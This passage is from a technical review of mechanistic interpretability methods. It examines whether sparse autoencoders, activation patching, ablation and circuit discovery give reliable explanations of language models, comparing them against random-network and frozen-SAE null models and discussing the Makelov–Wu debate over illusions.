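A random linear layer changes the directions that represent features but not how strongly each feature is active. If an SAE could find a latent for "small" before the layer, it may well find one afterwards that is active on the same words. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers with ReLUs kept this sparse structure and may have added to it. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. In that case,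 the label "small" is correct for the random network and may be correct for the trained one, but neither result is evidence of learning.

If this reading is right, the match should disappear where single inputs do not line up with useful concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest this is one reason an earlier study of chess models found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once does not correspond to any single move in the record of the game.

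The second reading is that the score is too coarse. It rates a latent for one word as highly as a latent for an abstract idea, so it cannot measure the main difference that training makes. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the automated labelling procedure. The entropy results support this reading, because entropy, measured on the same latents, showed a difference that the label scores had missed.

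### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data had already shown SAEs missing most of the known features, also built a null model for the SAE itself. They left the language model trained and prevented the SAE from learning some of its parts. They tested three variants:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps its random decoder directions throughout training and learns only when each latent should be active.
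- The **frozen encoder** keeps the random encoder directions that largely determine when its latents are active, and learns its activation thresholds and decoder.
- The **softly frozen decoder** can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. Researchers measured interpretability by how accurately a language model could use a latent's label to predict which texts would activate it. Sparse probing used a single latent. In causal editing, researchers replaced some latent activations for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still stated that people there speak French.

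| Test | Best frozen variant | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That is fair, but the table makes the frozen SAEs look better than any one of them was. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 in sparse probing and 0.55 in causal editing, while the softly frozen decoder scored 0.66 and 0.73.

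The frozen encoder scored lowest of the three variants in sparse probing, at 0.64, and only about 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Both scores depend on when a latent is active, which the other two variants were free to learn. Still, 0.64 is well above the chance level of 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by accident.

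"Match" is also too strong a word for many of the results. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests with three seeds on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In layer 19 of Gemma, for instance, it scored 0.81 in sparse probing, compared with 0.76 for the best frozen variant.

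Some of the ties come from how the tests are scored. The causal editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. In Llama, one frozen SAE had zero explained variance and performed at chance in probing, but it still scored 0.485 in causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The test could hardly have separated a good SAE from a useless one at that layer.

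Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before benchmark noise is unlikely to explain the difference. For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, slightly more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. For interpretability, it was 0.016, about half the gap between 0.87 and 0.90. He measured these thresholds on a different SAE for the same layer of Gemma, so they are only a rough guide. The newer version of sparse probing had a threshold of 0.004 and might separate trained from frozen SAEs more clearly.

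### How much can a softly frozen direction learn?

The softly frozen decoder produced the most surprising result, but it is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can find true features only by luck. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵.

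That calculation assumes that a single latent has to represent the feature. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a feature, it can turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Several latents can then combine. If *n* such latents are equally active and their random parts are at right angles to one another, the cosine between their sum and the feature is

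$$
\frac{0.6\,n}{\sqrt{0.36\,n^2 + 0.64\,n}}
$$

For ten latents this is 0.92. The random parts largely cancel and the shared part adds up, so a group of softly frozen latents could represent a feature quite well, although no single latent points in that feature's direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The results below are for the same layer, with all directions randomly initialized in the same way.

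| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen decoder) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

They emphasise that the probing and editing scores hardly fall as the limit tightens from 37 to 18 degrees, and take this as further evidence that the tests are insensitive. But small turns seem to matter a great deal for causal editing, since allowing 18 degrees closes about three quarters of the gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE in the first row. The softly frozen decoder probably learns something useful, so the fully frozen decoder is the cleaner null model for this test, and the trained SAE beats it easily.

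However, the softly frozen decoder may not differ much from that of an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues tracked an ordinary JumpReLU SAE and found that after 5 per cent of training, its explained variance was already 0.80 and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Its explained variance at the end of training was 0.86. If this is typical, much of an SAE's success at reconstruction comes from using nearly random directions well. That would also help explain why SAEs with different seeds share so few latents.

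Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes how researchers evaluate SAEs and is not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three frozen variants alongside any new design and comparing the results test by test. If the new design clearly beat them, researchers would have better evidence that it learns real features.

### Results that a random network does not reproduce

Agreement across seeds distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than label scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 than in those trained on the real model, and this held over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Many of the labels for the random network still scored highly. For these SAEs, recurrence across seeds is therefore some evidence that a latent reflects what the model learned.

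Random decoder directions would fail the same test, since two frozen decoders with different seeds would have almost no matching directions. With the same seed, all their directions would match, which is another reason to check that the runs started from different initializations.

The result does not carry over to every method. PCA, for example, agrees perfectly across seeds on both random and trained networks. Researchers who cite agreement as evidence need to measure how much agreement their method produces on a null model.

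*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a method that found almost no concepts in random networks. The method searches small groups of a model's raw dimensions, without training an SAE. A concept counts as found at a score of 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Concepts found in the random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0 of 175 |
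| Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 11 of 175 |

The random networks score above chance because similarities between token embeddings survive the random layers. The paper used only one random copy of each model. The formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can't give a *p*-value below 0.5 with one copy, so the evidence is the size of the gaps.

### Dependence on training is not correctness

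If a random network does not reproduce a result, the result depends on training, but possibly in a trivial way. Heap and colleagues found that the model before its first training step resembled the trained model less than versions with new random weights did. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and their randomisation preserved the trained size. A researcher who had compared the trained model only with the model before training might have mistaken a difference in scale for a learned mechanism.

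Errors that SAEs make in every run can also pass the test. The latent for words that start with S, which doesn't activate on "short", exists because the model learned about spelling and the SAE divided that knowledge badly. A random network probably wouldn't contain the same pattern, so the comparison would support the latent without revealing that it misses "short".

Comparing a trained network with a random one also can't show which of two explanations is right if both require training. A random network might have no counterpart to the neuron that is active for sentences about doctors who are all men, but this would support "doctor neuron" and "male neuron" equally. Likewise, a random network cannot multiply permutations, so the competing matrix and coset accounts of how a trained network does it would both have passed the comparison.

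## Changing the unit and watching the output

A comparison with a random network can show that a unit depends on training, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the unit in the trained model and observe the effect on the output. This is much better evidence than recurrence, but it can also mislead consistently. Changing some directions affects the output on input after input although the model doesn't normally use them, and changing some units that the model does use seems to have no effect.

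### Removing, copying and adding

Suppose an explanation names a direction *v*, of length 1, in a layer with activations *h*. Researchers intervene on it in three main ways, replacing *h* with

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{removing:}\quad & h - (v\cdot h)\,v \\
\text{copying:}\quad & h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v \\
\text{adding:}\quad & h + \alpha v
\end{aligned}
$$

where *v*·*h* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, *h*′ is the layer's activation on another input, and α is a number that the researcher chooses.

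Ablation removes a unit to test whether the model still works without it. Some researchers set the unit to its average value instead of zero. Steering vectors add more of the unit to test whether the output shifts in the expected direction.

Copying, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, tests whether the unit carries the information that distinguishes two inputs. A researcher might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the unit's value, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved value inserted. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the unit seems to carry the location.

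Checking whether an explanation recurs across inputs, seeds or prompts only compares explanations with one another. Changing the unit and watching the output tests the explanation against the model itself. For example, if BERT's later layers ignored a random direction, removing it would not change the output, even if the direction's label were accurate.

### Three neurons

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) presents a small network in which copying gives a misleading result. The network turns a number *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The output therefore always equals *x*, which reaches it through the third neuron. The first neuron isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always has an activation of 0.

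Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies values from a run in which the input was 5.

| What the researcher copies | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first and second neurons in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal of the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

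The diagonal is the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The first neuron, which carries the information but has no effect on the output, differs by 4 between the two runs. Copying along the diagonal spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each. The second neuron carries no information, but copying raises its activation to 2, a value that no input produces, and this adds 4 to the output.

Testing more inputs does not help, because for every pair of inputs the output changes exactly as it would if the researcher had copied the third neuron. Any direction (*a*, *b*, *c*) of length 1 with (*a* + *c*)(2*b* + *c*) = 1 gives the same outputs, and there are infinitely many of these besides the diagonal.

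### The same effect in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the earlier task, in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An earlier study had found that some attention heads, components that move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to choose the other name. An MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons, sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

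They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until copying along it changes the output as intended. They searched the MLP layer and the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name each copy removed. When a copy removes 100 per cent of the lead, the two names are level on average, and above that the wrong name is ahead.

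The MLP layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything later. This made it possible to separate the connected part of the direction from the disconnected part. For the residual stream, the separation was approximate, with whatever three of the later heads could read treated as connected.

| What they copied | MLP layer: lead removed | MLP layer: answers changed | Residual stream: lead removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
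|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the small network. Most of its effect depends on the disconnected part, and copying the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and sentence patterns. A direction with a stronger effect existed even after the MLP layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, so training was not necessary to create one.

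In GPT2-XL, a larger model, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the answer for one landmark to the answer for another. Again the effect disappeared when they copied only the connected part of the direction or the whole layer. This may explain why ROME, a method that replaces a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as other researchers had noticed. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that the intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

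### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test for an illusion to the small network's third neuron, which both sides consider a correct answer. Copying along the neuron's connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so by that standard the third neuron would be an illusion too.

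However, the result depends on whether the connected part is rescaled. The original code rescales it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expected to strengthen their point. Instead, the output reaches 5, so the third neuron passes. The diagonal also passes, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, and both tests copy along it. Without rescaling, the diagonal does better than the third neuron, at 2.6 against 1.8. Neither version of the test can identify the right direction in this network, although the test is more informative in an MLP layer with hundreds of connected dimensions.

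Their more general argument is that the small network has several correct descriptions. If we describe the first two neurons by their diagonal and the direction at right angles to it, the output becomes

$$
x - x + x
$$

where the diagonal contributes the first *x*, the other direction contributes −*x*, and the third neuron contributes the last *x*. Copying along the diagonal changes only the first term. On this description, the diagonal carries the input just as the third neuron does. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. For GPT-2, they reply, a similar description would have to mix the activations of the MLP layer with those of other components, which seem to do different jobs.

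Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. GPT-2 completes about 92 per cent of the sentences correctly, so they see a direction that changes 4.2 per cent of the answers as a failure to find anything. They add that the lead can be a misleading measure, since a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half of it. But the average lead in this task corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 per cent of that would leave odds of about 6 to 1, a substantial change for one component. Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on any other pair, so it might only insert the answer.

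Both sides find the signal about name position in the residual stream and accept that copying along the diagonal has the effect described. They disagree about whether an explanation can correctly predict that effect and still be wrong about the model. Wu and colleagues think such directions are facts about the geometry of the network, and that the network may have more than one correct abstraction. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to identify the path the model uses when nobody intervenes. They also find it implausible that every apparently idle MLP layer contains two signals that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues if the question is what the model has learned. Their objection matters less to someone who only wants to control the output.

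### When removing a real part changes nothing

Removing a unit can mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting that the model doesn't use it. In the earlier example, either of two nodes, *A* and *B*, is enough to produce the output. Removing one has no effect on any input, but removing both destroys the computation. A researcher who tested one node at a time would always conclude that neither matters.

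Copying works better here, but only in one direction. Copying a 1 into *A* when the input is 0 changes the output, but copying a 0 into *A* when the input is 1 doesn't, because *B* is still 1.

In language models, removing a unit may also activate a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence for this, which is known as the hydra effect. Suppose an attention head normally adds 3 points to the right answer's lead. If a backup head adds 2.5 points once the first head is removed, the measured effect is only 0.5 points, and the researcher will greatly underestimate the first head's normal contribution.

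Removing several components at once can expose such backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, which make 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

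They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned every neuron in the circuit a logical operation that fitted its activations. This produced 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. A placement of the steps on neurons passed if copying those neurons' values from one input to another always changed the output as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas this way and found 159 placements that passed, including some for each formula.

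The numbers are large partly because a neuron's activation is not simply 0 or 1. In another of their XOR networks, one neuron can represent either "the inputs are not both 1" or XOR itself, depending on where the researcher draws the line between low and high activation. Other interpretations differ only in how a neuron would respond to a combination that no input produces.

Some of the differences are trivial. In that network, two of the four formulas that passed use the same neurons and differ only in whether, for example, a neuron represents "both inputs are 1" or its opposite. The counts therefore exaggerate the disagreement, but some of it is real, because the step "at least one input is 1" could be in either of two neurons.

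When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but preferring simpler circuits still didn't narrow the explanations to one.

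Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. All these networks are tiny compared with language models. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear at larger scale, but argue that someone would need to show why.

### Circuits that change with the analysis

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search with different reasonable settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied settings such as how to disable components, how to measure the result and how large a circuit may be. On a scale where lower means more stable, circuits of a fixed size scored 0.27 and random circuits of the same size scored 0.42, so the search found more than noise. But the circuits agreed in function hardly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015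 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

This is compatible with the single shared computation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which varied the words in the prompts rather than the analysis.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two sources of variation in circuits. Circuits change when researchers draw a new sample of similar prompts, and the paper's improved search method, CEAP, greatly reduces this variation. Circuits also change when researchers reword the prompts, which the paper attributes to the model's tendency to use different circuits for different sentence patterns. A better search would not remove this second kind of variation, and a single circuit for the whole task might be misleading.

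Other methods try to extract a stable circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search with many settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will not change when researchers swap some of the examples that define a concept. These methods can reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, but *CIRCUS* states that its frequencies apply only to the chosen family of settings, which may share an error.

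### Matching any network to any algorithm

The number of explanations also depends on how much freedom researchers have in translating between a network and an algorithm. An alignment map redescribes a layer's activations as new variables without losing information. The researcher replaces the value of one variable with its value from another input, converts the variables back into activations, and lets the network continue. In DAS the map is linear, so it amounts to choosing new axes for the activations.

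Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, some map will perfectly match any network to any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
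- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from its activation and calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After the copy, it can produce an activation that leads to the right output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

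The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues got similar results for them in experiments. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a version of the task about John and Mary. The algorithm first determined the order of the names and then chose the answer. With nonlinear maps, they aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They could also align it with the two smallest models after training, although these never learned the task.

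The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched it almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps followed the model's progress more closely, but even they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, and the match became poor. They therefore suggest making generalisation central to such tests. They also suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the model represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no accepted rule for doing so.

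Restricting the map to linear functions does not solve every problem, because the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer was linear and worked on new names.

### What makes an intervention informative

When researchers train a direction or a map to produce an effect, the effect shows only that one exists. A flexible enough search may find one for almost any network. The evidence is stronger if the explanation specifies the unit and the expected effect before the experiment.

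The prediction also has to differ from what rival explanations predict. The absolute-value test on the permutation networks seemed decisive until a network that could not use the proposed algorithm gave the same result. In the three-neuron network, copying along the diagonal cannot show whether the input travels through the first two neurons or the third, since the output should be 5 either way. Copying the first two neurons in full is a better test. If they carried the input, the output should be 5, but it stays at 1. The description *x* − *x* + *x* can still explain this result, but only with the added claim that the two neurons contain signals that cancel.

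More kinds of intervention can help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding questions can never increase the number of candidates that answer all of them perfectly. Adding questions is the main remedy when a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient. When the candidates are so flexible that many fit the data, the paper recommends restricting them instead, for example by limiting their complexity.

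Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, as it did for the map that failed on new names. The MLP direction passed that test, but the search also succeeded with random weights, so researchers should run the same search, with the same freedom, on a null model.

The residual stream of GPT-2 provides a more convincing case. From the weights and activations of the later heads, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction should most affect which of the two names those heads promote. Although they did not train this direction to change the answer, copying along it removed 111.5 per cent of the right name's lead and changed 45.1 per cent of the answers. Restricting it to its connected part reduced these figures only slightly, to 106.5 and 40.6 per cent. The direction that DAS found there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the calculated direction, compared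 with about 0.03 for random directions. This check was possible because an earlier study had identified the heads that read the signal. Researchers have no such analysis for most behaviours of language models.
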